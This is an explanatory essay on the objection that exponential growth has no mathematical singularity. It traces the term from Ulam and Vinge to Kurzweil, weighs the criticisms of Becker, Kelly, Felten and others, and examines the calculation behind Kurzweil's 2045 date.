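# The objection that exponential growth has no "singularity"

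## What is a singularity in mathematics, and what did Vinge mean by the word?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on the future, forecasts a technological "Singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence will have so far surpassed human intelligence that nobody today can predict what follows. He bases this forecast on extending trends he describes as exponential, above all the growth of computing power. Critics, including Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, object that an exponential curve contains no singularity, because its value is finite at every date. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date requires a different kind of curve, such as a hyperbola.

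The objection concerns both mathematics and the meaning of the word "singularity". The mathematics is short, and nobody disputes it. Several people have used the word since the 1950s, and some of them were not thinking of a curve.

### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved, most often because it has no finite value there. The standard example is 1/x, which is 10 at x = 0.1, a million at x = 0.000001, and undefined at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero, the graph climbs ever closer to the vertical line at x = 0 without touching it. This line is called a vertical asymptote. A sharp corner can also count as a singularity, but the objection to Kurzweil concerns vertical asymptotes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the word in this sense in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where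 a model of growth has a singularity if its curve has a vertical asymptote at a particular future time.

Whether a growing quantity ever meets such a line depends on how its growth rate varies with its size. In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to the current size. The simplest case is dx/dt = x, where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes with time. If x starts at 1, the solution is e^t, where e is about 2.718. It grows quickly, reaching about 22,000 at t = 10 and a 44-digit number at t = 100, but it is finite for every t.

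If a quantity grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, as in dx/dt = x², then doubling its size quadruples its growth rate. Starting again from 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which is the curve 1/x reversed so that it rises as t approaches 1. It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1. This growth is called hyperbolic, and the moment t = 1 is a finite-time singularity. After that moment the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or the speed of a computer.

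Doubling times make the difference easier to see. An exponential always takes the same time to double. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles ten times in 20 years, growing by a factor of 1,024. It grows by the same factor in every later 20-year period but never reaches infinity.

Suppose instead that the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up as 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, and the total never passes four years, because the time left before year 4 after each doubling equals the time that doubling took. Infinitely many doublings fit in before that date, and at year 4 the curve, a hyperbola with the formula 4/(4 − t) where t is in years, is infinite. This curve and the steady two-year doubling both start at 1 and reach 2 after two years, so measurements at only those two times could not tell them apart. By year 3.75 the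 exponential has reached about 3.7 and the hyperbola 16.

These numbers come from an argument about AI. Ray Solomonoff, one of the field's founders, pointed out in 1985 that if machines did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next. Ord calls this a toy model and lists several practical obstacles to it, but it illustrates the arithmetic very well.

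Growth leads to a singularity if the quantity would reach infinity in a finite time. That time is the sum of the times needed for each small gain, and each of those is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth at that point. For dx/dt = x, starting from 1, the time needed to reach size x is the natural logarithm of x, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. For dx/dt = x², the time is 1 − 1/x, which never exceeds 1, so the quantity reaches infinity at time 1.

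By the same test, double exponential growth lies between the two. In this kind of growth the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in e^(e^t). Ord derives it from the equation dx/dt = x ln x, in which the speed rises slightly more than in proportion to size ("ln" is the natural logarithm). Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, as the hyperbola's does, but too slowly for infinitely many doublings to happen in a finite time. Starting from 2, the successive doublings take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, and the later ones shrink roughly as 1/5, 1/6, 1/7. The total of these times grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 7 units after a thousand doublings and about 14 after a million.

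| Growth | Equation | Curve | Successive doubling times | Infinite at a definite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = x | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 … | No |
| Double exponential | dx/dt = x ln x | 2^(e^t) | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 … | No |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = x² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 … | Yes, at t = 1 |

Growth is superexponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking. The table has two examples, and only one ends in a singularity, so growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a definite date. The double exponential has no singularity, but squaring the logarithm in its equation, to give x(ln x)², is enough to produce one.

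Everyday usage blurs these distinctions, and so do some explanations of the term. The blog essay *We need a better word than "Singularity"* introduces the idea with 1/x and describes 1/x as increasing "exponentially" as x approaches zero, but the growth is hyperbolic.

### Why an exponential has no special date

An exponential curve has no "knee", the bend many people see on a graph where a long flat stretch gives way to a steep climb. The curve grows by the same factor over any fixed length of time, so any two stretches of equal length have the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled. On a graph of the two-year doubling over 20 years, with 1,024 at the top, the line stays near the bottom until about year 14. On a graph over 40 years, the bend appears at about year 34, and the value at year 20, which was at the top of the first graph, is only about a thousandth of the way up.

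An exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the page stand for equal multiplications. The University of Maryland's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* (2007) explains that only a constant growth factor makes a straight line, and that a rising factor means growth faster than exponential. A hyperbola bends upward even on this scale, and its vertical asymptote stays at the same date however anyone draws the axes. An exponential has no such date, so anyone who wants one has to add a criterion, such as a level that the quantity must reach.

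A date of that kind can still be a wrong prediction. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to the history of human population, and his curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to the essay *1960*, the exact day was mostly a joke. That date has now passed, and world population is somewhat above eight billion. One reason population stopped following the curve is that doubling times would have had to shrink to nothing, and a human population cannot do much more than double in a generation.

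Researchers who use hyperbolic models mostly know this. Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models of AI believes that the quantity in them will really become infinite. They expect the model to fail some time before the singularity, and they find it useful if it fits well until then. Physicists often treat singularities similarly, as signs of where a theory must break down and something it leaves out must take over. Vinge's best-known definition of the word is also about models breaking down.

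### How the word reached Vinge

The word entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the idea one sentence, without an equation or a date, and it is unclear how much of the wording was von Neumann's.

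"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the theory of complex functions. It means a point near which a function does not settle towards any value or towards infinity, and comes as close as you like to every number. The function 1/x has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, at x = 0. If the two men had the technical sense in mind, they were picturing something more erratic than a curve that rises to infinity. They may equally have been using a term from their own field, mathematics, loosely.

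The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that the first such machine would arrive in the twentieth century. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the concept, though the famous passage contains neither the word "singularity" nor a growth law. If every generation of machines is better than the last by the same proportion, the process is exponential when each generation takes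 equally long to build, but has a singularity when each takes half as long as the one before.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints his recollection that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, along with the key passage of a short piece he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge wrote there that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history will then have reached a change as hard to penetrate as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The equations of general relativity do give infinite values at that center, but Vinge used the image to convey that nobody can see in. (Kurzweil later used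 the event horizon, the edge of the black hole, as his image.) Vinge then complained, as a novelist, that an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead now needs a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once greater minds drive progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of even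 greater minds. He thought it fair to call this event a singularity because from then on our old models "must be discarded" and a different reality takes over.

### Did Vinge mean infinity?

In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kevin Kelly (1995) described a singularity as the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked Vinge what that meant for a culture. Vinge, though a mathematician, did not answer in terms of curves. He called his vision very narrow. If we ever make machines as smart as humans, he said, machines smarter than any human will follow soon after, and that is the end of the human era. He said he chose the name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He gave much the same reason in an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, calling the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

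Vinge's 1993 essay also emphasizes superhuman intelligence. He thought von Neumann had probably meant ordinary technical progress, but wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, we would get an excess of technology that we never properly absorbed. If the Singularity failed to come, he suggested, hardware might level off early in the new century because we could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. We would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. Rapid technical progress was therefore not enough for Vinge's Singularity. Progress did not have to become infinite either, since minds well above ours would make the future impossible for us to foresee even while their intelligence was finite.

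Vinge's essay describes the coming change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Taken literally, that is growth without a singularity, so the objection made against Kurzweil would apply to Vinge's phrase too. But Vinge also wrote that greater minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If each generation improves on the last by at least the same proportion, intervals that keep shrinking mean superexponential growth. Vinge did not say how quickly they would shrink, which determines whether they add up to a finite time, and so a definite date, like 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or go on for ever, as in double exponential growth. He most likely used "exponential" in its everyday sense of "extremely fast".

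Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to put Vinge's idea into equations and interpreted it in two ways. In *Simple equations for Vinge's technological singularity* (1999), he explained the singularity as a curve of progress that reaches infinite slope in finite time. Four years later, in *Simpler equations for Vinge's technological singularity* (2003), he wrote that Vinge does not suggest an actual infinity. The two readings can be reconciled if the first describes Moravec's own formula and the second describes what Vinge expected to happen. The blog essay *singularity as phase transition* (2011) says that Vinge did not take up the idea of a mathematical singularity in 1993, although he knew of von Neumann's hint of one.

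Later surveys of the term mostly associate Vinge with unpredictability. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature and placed Vinge under "prediction horizon", the view that rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. He also noted that Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several meanings. The ninth meaning is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg found few if any people thought plausible. He complained that the word "singularity" had led many readers to assume a mathematical singularity and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

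The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses of the word. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The very strict sense is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers preferred a moderate sense, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the infinity. Vinge's writings support both the loose and moderate senses, but very little in them supports the strict one apart from the borrowed name and the black hole comparison. He took from mathematics and physics the idea of a place where a description stops working, and applied it to our descriptions of the future.

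### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from the growth of technology. His "law of accelerating returns", which Sandberg summarizes from a 2001 essay, is a claim about evolution in general, and Kurzweil treats biology and technology as two successive stages of it. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so the rate of progress increases exponentially, and so do the "returns", such as speed or value for money. A second feedback comes from resources. As a process like computation becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

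In Kurzweil's account, long-term exponential growth is a chain of S-curves. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential and the curve levels off. Then a new method replaces it and the growth continues.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the book that made the term popular, Kurzweil expected human-level artificial intelligence by about 2030 and the Singularity in 2045. The law behind those dates describes exponential growth, with double exponential growth where the second feedback operates, and both curves are finite in every year, including 2045.

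## What exactly do Becker and the earlier critics object to?

Kurzweil's critics tend to conflate four claims. The first is that "singularity" is the wrong word for exponential growth. The second is that no point on an exponential is special, so the curve gives no reason to pick 2045 over any other year. The third is that the acceleration in Kurzweil's chart of history is an artifact of the chart, and the fourth is that exponential growth in the real world always levels off or stops. Only the first two belong to the objection that exponential growth has no singularity. Someone could accept both, call the event something else, and still expect everything Kurzweil forecasts for 2045.

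### Becker's chapter

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the second chapter of *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) traces the name "Singularity" to mathematics, where a function can break down at some point, most often by going to infinity. He writes that the function in this case is the rate of progress. He then describes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as an exponential trend, but does not mention that the name doesn't fit such a trend.

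Becker does distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth in discussing the 1960 population formula, which he calls hyperbolic and faster than any exponential. A reader can infer from the two passages that Kurzweil's curve has no singularity, but Becker never says so outright in the chapter's main text. He uses the population example to show that even this faster-than-exponential growth came to an end. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9 percent by 2023.

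Becker's main argument, in the chapter and elsewhere, is that exponential trends end. In StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, he said that the only law of nature about exponential trends "is they end". This argument does not depend on Kurzweil's use of the word "singularity".

### The wrong word, and no special point

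Others made the objection in its pure form long before Becker's book. Tim Tyler's essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* states that exponential curves have no singular points, because every part looks like every other part. Tyler credits an earlier writer, Lyle Burkhead, with a section headed "Exponential functions don't have singularities!" Tyler wants futurists to drop the word "singularity", which he thinks makes them look incompetent, and return to I. J. Good's term "intelligence explosion". He notes that real explosions begin with exponential growth and then peter out.

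Tyler also argues that history, like the curve, has no special moment. He reasons that machines will overtake people gradually, because people vary widely in intelligence. Machines already far exceed us at some tasks and lag behind at others, and they already help to design other machines. He expects that nobody will ever look back and name the date of the singularity. This is a forecast about AI, and it could be wrong even though the mathematics is right.

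When Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in September 2005, readers complained online about its talk of a "knee of the curve", which an exponential does not have. One reader added that exponentials have no vertical asymptotes either. The book describes the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, which is easier to defend. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, a collection of reviews, grants that the curve is self-similar but argues that its consequences reach a knee for observers whose standards stay roughly constant. The timing of such a knee depends on the observer's standard. If a quantity doubles every two years, an observer who is ten times harder to impress will see the knee between six and seven years later.

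Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, took the point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). An exponential on ordinary axes always looks steepest at the right-hand edge of the graph, wherever that edge is, so he concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with us. He reposted the essay in 2026 because he thinks people still believe in the singularity.

Kelly's mathematics is imprecise in places. He speaks of an "infinite slope" at the end of the graph, but the slope of an exponential is finite everywhere and only looks vertical because of the scale. He also says that every point on the curve is a singularity, when none is. Neither error undermines his conclusion that we can't infer the date from how steep the curve looks at its right-hand end.

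Writers with a background in mathematics or physics have mostly objected to the word "singularity." Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* contrasts Kurzweil's exponential growth with the function 1/(t − t₀), which becomes infinite when t reaches t₀. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, by a writer who trained as a mathematician, objects that the term implies a hyperbola and that hyperbolas are rare in our universe. It adds that a simple exponential could describe the explosion even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into uranium-235.

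In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) objects to taking any predicted singularity literally. In the first model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. A quick calculation showed that they would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending up at zero distance with an infinitely strong attraction. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut thinks a predicted technological singularity should likewise be taken as a sign that the model is wrong. However, his rule applies when a formula divides by zero, which an exponential never does. He argues separately against extending exponentials, on the evidence that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is levelling off.

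Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the case most carefully in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He wrote that a literal singularity requires machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect this. He added that even "ordinary" superexponential growth does not produce a singularity, and this is true of double exponential growth.

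Felten also claimed that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a comment under the post. He wrote that almost every measure of human output has grown superexponentially over the long run, and that population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 percent. Those rates correspond to doubling times of roughly 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but he asked whether they could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year, since most people would call that a singularity. On this view, Felten's mathematical point is correct but puts very little limit on how fast future growth could be.

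### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

On page 17 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil printed a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each dot is a milestone in evolution or technology. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the milestone occurred, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the dots lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

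Suppose the gap after each milestone is always half the time left before some end date. The gap and the time left then shrink by the same factor at each step, so the milestones form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If one milestone comes 1,024 years before the end date, the next comes 512 years before it, then 256, then 128. After ten steps one year is left, and infinitely many more milestones fit into that year. If each milestone doubles some measure of progress, progress is proportional to 1 divided by the time left, which is a hyperbola.

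If progress were exponential, the dots on the chart would level off as they approached the present. Suppose the gaps halve every century and are now ten years long. They were 20 years long a century ago and 40 two centuries ago, but they have hardly changed over the past few decades, so the most recent dots would sit near ten years. Becker is therefore right to say in a caption that Kurzweil's chart does not depict an exponential trend. He calls it a linear countdown to the present moment on a logarithmic scale.

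Kurzweil's chart measures time back from the present, so the hyperbola ends at the present. His line stopped about 30 years before that. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the present and found that the singularity was happening now. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

Becker argues that the line is straight because we see history logarithmically. He borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players name one real person from each century, working backwards. Most people manage the recent centuries easily and run out of names somewhere before 1400. Similarly, if people remembered, say, three milestones from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and three from each earlier tenfold stretch, the dots would fall roughly along a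 straight line even if important events had always happened at a steady rate. The geometry of the graph also contributes, because no dot can lie above the diagonal. Every milestone except the latest has already been followed by another, so the gap between the two can't be longer than the time since the earlier one.

Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by saying that he found the same trend in milestones from fifteen different sources. But all fifteen compilers were looking back from roughly the same date, so they could easily share the bias. Becker lists omissions that would spoil the line, among them gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the periodic table and the railroad. He also notes that the biological milestones mostly lead towards human beings, and that the Industrial Revolution counts as a single dot when it could have been many. The chart would therefore look much the same whether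 or not history had accelerated.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that one may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the quantity, such as computing power per dollar, is on a logarithmic one. Even then, one has to check that new technologies will be available to continue the trend. He said charts like the "Countdown" were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had sped up.

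He is right about the axes. A logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future, or even the present, which would be infinitely far along it. But if nobody can extend the line, the "Countdown to Singularity" chart cannot be used to date the singularity. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 has to rest on his other charts, such as those of computing power, which show calendar time on a linear axis and are unaffected by Drum's extension.

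### "Fourteen years, then seven"

Kurzweil sometimes describes progress in a way that sounds faster than exponential. He reckons that the twentieth century achieved about as much as 20 years would at the pace of the year 2000. Another 20 years' worth of progress would then take 14 years, and the same again would take seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L* of one of his books, takes this as the start of an endless halving: 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. By his count, after about 27 years a century's worth of change would take roughly eight hours. Bess finds this absurd and attributes the result to the nature of exponential trends.

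However, intervals that keep halving imply hyperbolic growth. These intervals add up to 28 years, so on Bess's reading, progress would become infinite in 2028, seventeen years before Kurzweil's date.

If the rate of progress instead grows exponentially, doubling every decade, the first two numbers are fairly similar but the later ones are not. The total progress made in the t years after 2000, measured in years at the pace of 2000, is 14.4 × (2^(t/10) − 1). It reaches 20 after about 12.5 years, 40 after 19.2, 60 after 23.7 and 80 after 27.1.

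| Portion of 20 years' progress | Time if each takes half as long as the last | Time if the rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Second | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| Fifteenth | under 8 hours | about 11 months |
| All portions together | 28 years | no limit |

In the exponential case, the nth portion takes about 14.4/n years when n is large. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so no end date follows. The exponential reading also fits better with Kurzweil's expectation elsewhere that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress. Doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years, whereas endless halving would give an infinite amount before a third of the century had passed.

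### Exponentials that end

Bess's second argument, which does not depend on this arithmetic, uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and the number doubles repeatedly within microseconds. The reaction stops when the fuel runs out or the explosion blows it apart. According to Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge accepted in a 1995 talk that exponential growth within a specific process is bound to saturate.

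Becker gives this argument the most space. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom, and a silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometers across. Moore's law was also becoming harder to sustain well before that limit. Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that the number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew eighteenfold. He sees this as diminishing returns, the opposite of Kurzweil's law.

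Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but his argument relies on new technologies taking over from old ones. Becker answers with the history of human speed. For thousands of years nobody could reliably go faster than a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Trains, cars, airplanes and rockets then took over from one another, just as Kurzweil's account requires, until three astronauts on Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour in May 1969. Nobody went faster in the next half-century, because no new technology made it easier. A chain of S-curves can evidently end too, though we can't tell from one example when the chain in computing will end.

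The S-curve argument applies to exponential and hyperbolic growth alike, so it doesn't bear on whether the word "singularity" is correct. It also leaves open how high the curve will go. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads spreading over a pond, and Becker is right that they must stop once they have covered it. But we can measure a pond in advance, and nobody knows how far machine intelligence can go before it meets a limit. Becker does offer some evidence that progress requires more and more computing power, citing researchers at MIT and the University of Brasília who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in tasks such as weather prediction, chess and Go.

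The futurist David Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, calls this line of attack a strawman. He argues that concern about AI escaping human control depends on whether progress can reach the point where AI systems improve the design of further AI systems, not on smooth exponential curves. Wood sees plenty of room for such progress even if individual transistors stop shrinking, through specialized chips, large networks of chips, synthetic training data and new software architectures.

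Wood is right that an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would justify the concern, and Becker's chapter does not show that the ceiling is low. But much of the chapter is about Kurzweil's timetable, and his forecast for 2045 does depend on exponential trends continuing. Wood does not defend the timetable. He lists "Singularity timescale determinism" among the confusions that he thinks have given the subject a bad name.

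## Does Kurzweil's metaphor answer the objection?

Kurzweil accepts the mathematics, and has said since at least 2002 that nothing in his forecast becomes infinite. He describes the word "singularity" as a metaphor, taken from the physics of black holes, for an event that is hard to see beyond. If that is all the word means, it doesn't matter that an exponential curve has no point at which it becomes infinite. The metaphor does much less to support his choice of the year 2045, because the comparison with a black hole gives no basis for a date.

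### How Kurzweil explains the word

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), the transhumanist philosopher Max More contrasted two pictures of the singularity, a "wall" beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future and a "surge" of rapid but far from infinite change. Kurzweil thought his exponential trends implied at least a surge. To him a wall meant infinite change, and he compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, where he said the density of matter is infinite. He had already debated wall versus surge with Hans Moravec, and there too he said he was not defining a mathematical singularity.

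By 2005 Kurzweil was using the event horizon as a metaphor for his own view. The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* defines the Singularity without reference to a curve, as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil then traces the word through mathematics and astrophysics, and prints a graph of 1/x with the caption "A mathematical singularity". On the next page he calls the Singularity the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", in which technology appears to expand at infinite speed, but adds that growth rates remain finite and that there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". A few pages later he gives our inability to see past the event horizon as one reason for the name.

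The disclaimer is clear enough, but the graph next to it shows a hyperbola, which his forecast does not follow. This partly excuses critics who thought he was claiming a vertical asymptote.

In the book's Epilogue, under the heading "How Singular?", Kurzweil denies that computation, memory or any other measurable quantity will reach infinity. He estimates that the whole universe could perform about 10^90 calculations per second, and mentions theories that might allow 10^120. In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, he wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon, where densities are large but not infinite, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He agreed with Kelly that the Singularity is "not a discrete event".

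Kurzweil restates this account more plainly in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He writes that exponential growth "does not imply infinity" and that the metaphor captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present intelligence. He adds that we will enhance our minds quickly enough to adapt as the shift happens.

So Kurzweil did not invent the metaphor to answer Kelly's objection. It is an odd fit for the name "Singularity", though, because his explanation relies on the event horizon, which is the boundary around a black hole, and the singularity is at the center.

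### Why a smooth curve can have sudden effects

Exponential growth has no special point, since each doubling is mathematically like any other, but it can still cause an abrupt change if it reaches a fixed limit, such as the size of a lake. In Kurzweil's story, the owner of a lake sees that lily pads cover less than 1 percent of it and goes on vacation. Seven doublings later, they cover the whole lake and the fish are dead.

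He makes the same argument in his reply to Kelly, using the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and then 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic scale, but the second had far greater consequences because the network was by then big enough to matter to ordinary people and businesses.

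For the Singularity, the fixed quantity is the speed at which an unenhanced person can take in new things. Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and work a million times faster. They would produce a century of progress in an hour, and unenhanced people could not follow it. Even if the growth were smooth, history would seem to them to break at that point.

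This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a self-similar curve cannot bring a sudden change, but it doesn't give an exact date. The internet became important at some point during many doublings, and few people would try to name the year. Kurzweil's description of the Singularity as a "period" fits the example better than his date of 2045.

### The comparison with physics

Kurzweil also argues in the *Epilogue* that his use of "singularity" is "no less appropriate" than physicists'. He says they speak of a singularity at the center of a black hole even though quantum mechanics rules out infinite density. Most physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove the infinity, but nobody has yet confirmed such a theory.

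But physicists use the word because their equations give an infinite value, which Kurzweil's exponential does not. Their usage would better support applying the word to hyperbolic models, which also give an infinite value. Sandberg quotes a paper on such models, in which the singularities are idealizations that do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

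In the epilogue, Kurzweil tries to get closer to the mathematical sense of "singularity". He writes that if our descendants could create and colonize other universes, their intelligence "would ultimately be capable of exceeding any specific finite level", which he says is exactly what we can say of singularities in mathematical functions.

Kurzweil's metaphor doesn't answer the objection, because of the word "ultimately". Exponential growth exceeds any given finite level if it continues for long enough. A quantity that doubles every year passes 10^90 times its starting value after 299 years, and 10^120 times after 399. Even a counter that goes up by one a day eventually passes any given number. A function with a singularity passes every finite level before a definite date. Kurzweil gave the correct definition on the previous page, where he wrote that the function exceeds any finite value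 "at nearby points".

### Where 2045 comes from

The date comes from a calculation about hardware. Kurzweil estimates that a computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does. He rounds the population up to ten billion, which gives 10^26 for all living human brains together. He then projects how much computing the world will buy each year.

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's spending would therefore buy 10^26 calculations per second, about the capacity of all human brains. He did not count this as the Singularity, because it would not yet profoundly expand our intelligence. He chose 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which would bring a year's purchases to 10^35, a billion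 times the capacity of all human brains.

Nothing about the curve makes a factor of a billion special. A factor of one would put the Singularity in the early 2030s. A set of questions and answers about the book, also called *The Singularity Is Near*, gives both this criterion and a different one, that the Singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The second criterion matches the metaphor, but Kurzweil does not show that people would lose track when machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than a thousand or a trillion times.

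Kurzweil can reply that the exact threshold hardly matters. He calculated that if he had underestimated the brain's computing needs by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and that a billionfold underestimate would delay it by about 21 years. The delays are short because, under exponential growth, ten doublings make up for a thousandfold error.

The projected date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. The 2005 projection had $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second by 2025 and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is 33 doublings in about 20 years, or one every seven months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the current doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking, which is double exponential growth. His 2024 book puts the doubling time for computing power per dollar at about sixteen months. In an interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity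 Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time.

Kurzweil's newer figures don't lead to the old threshold by 2045. He told the interviewer that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, so $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10^14. If that was true in 2023, the last year on the book's graph, and the sixteen-month doubling continues, $1,000 will buy about 1.2 × 10^19 in 2045. With spending of $1 trillion a year, the computing bought that year would have roughly 120 times the capacity of all human brains, compared with a billion times in the 2005 calculation. It would reach a billion times in the mid-2070s, or a little over four years earlier with ten times the spending. Better software could also bring the date forward, but the original calculation counted only hardware.

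Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045, but he now uses a different criterion for it, which may well be more interesting than the old one. In 2024 he described it as the point at which people connected to computers in the cloud extend their minds "many millions-fold".

Kurzweil has also placed the steep part of the curve at different times. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 he wrote that we entered "the sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. These statements are compatible if the knee is broad, but they also fit Kelly's view that the steep part moves forward as time passes.

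### A horizon that recedes

A black hole's event horizon is in a definite place, but a limit of foresight could move ahead of us as the horizon at sea moves ahead of a ship. In 2002 More argued that although we can see fewer years ahead as progress speeds up, the date at which our foresight runs out still moves further into the future. Kurzweil accepted this. He said people would enhance themselves and so understand changes they could not follow today, and that someone, if only a superintelligence, would always be able to understand the changes under way.

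In a simple model, people can foresee a fixed amount of progress, and the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimated in 2005. If someone in 2005 could see as far ahead as 2045, then in 2025 they could see to mid-2047, and in 2045 to mid-2054. The horizon gets closer, from 40 years away to about 22 and then to nine or ten, but nobody ever reaches it.

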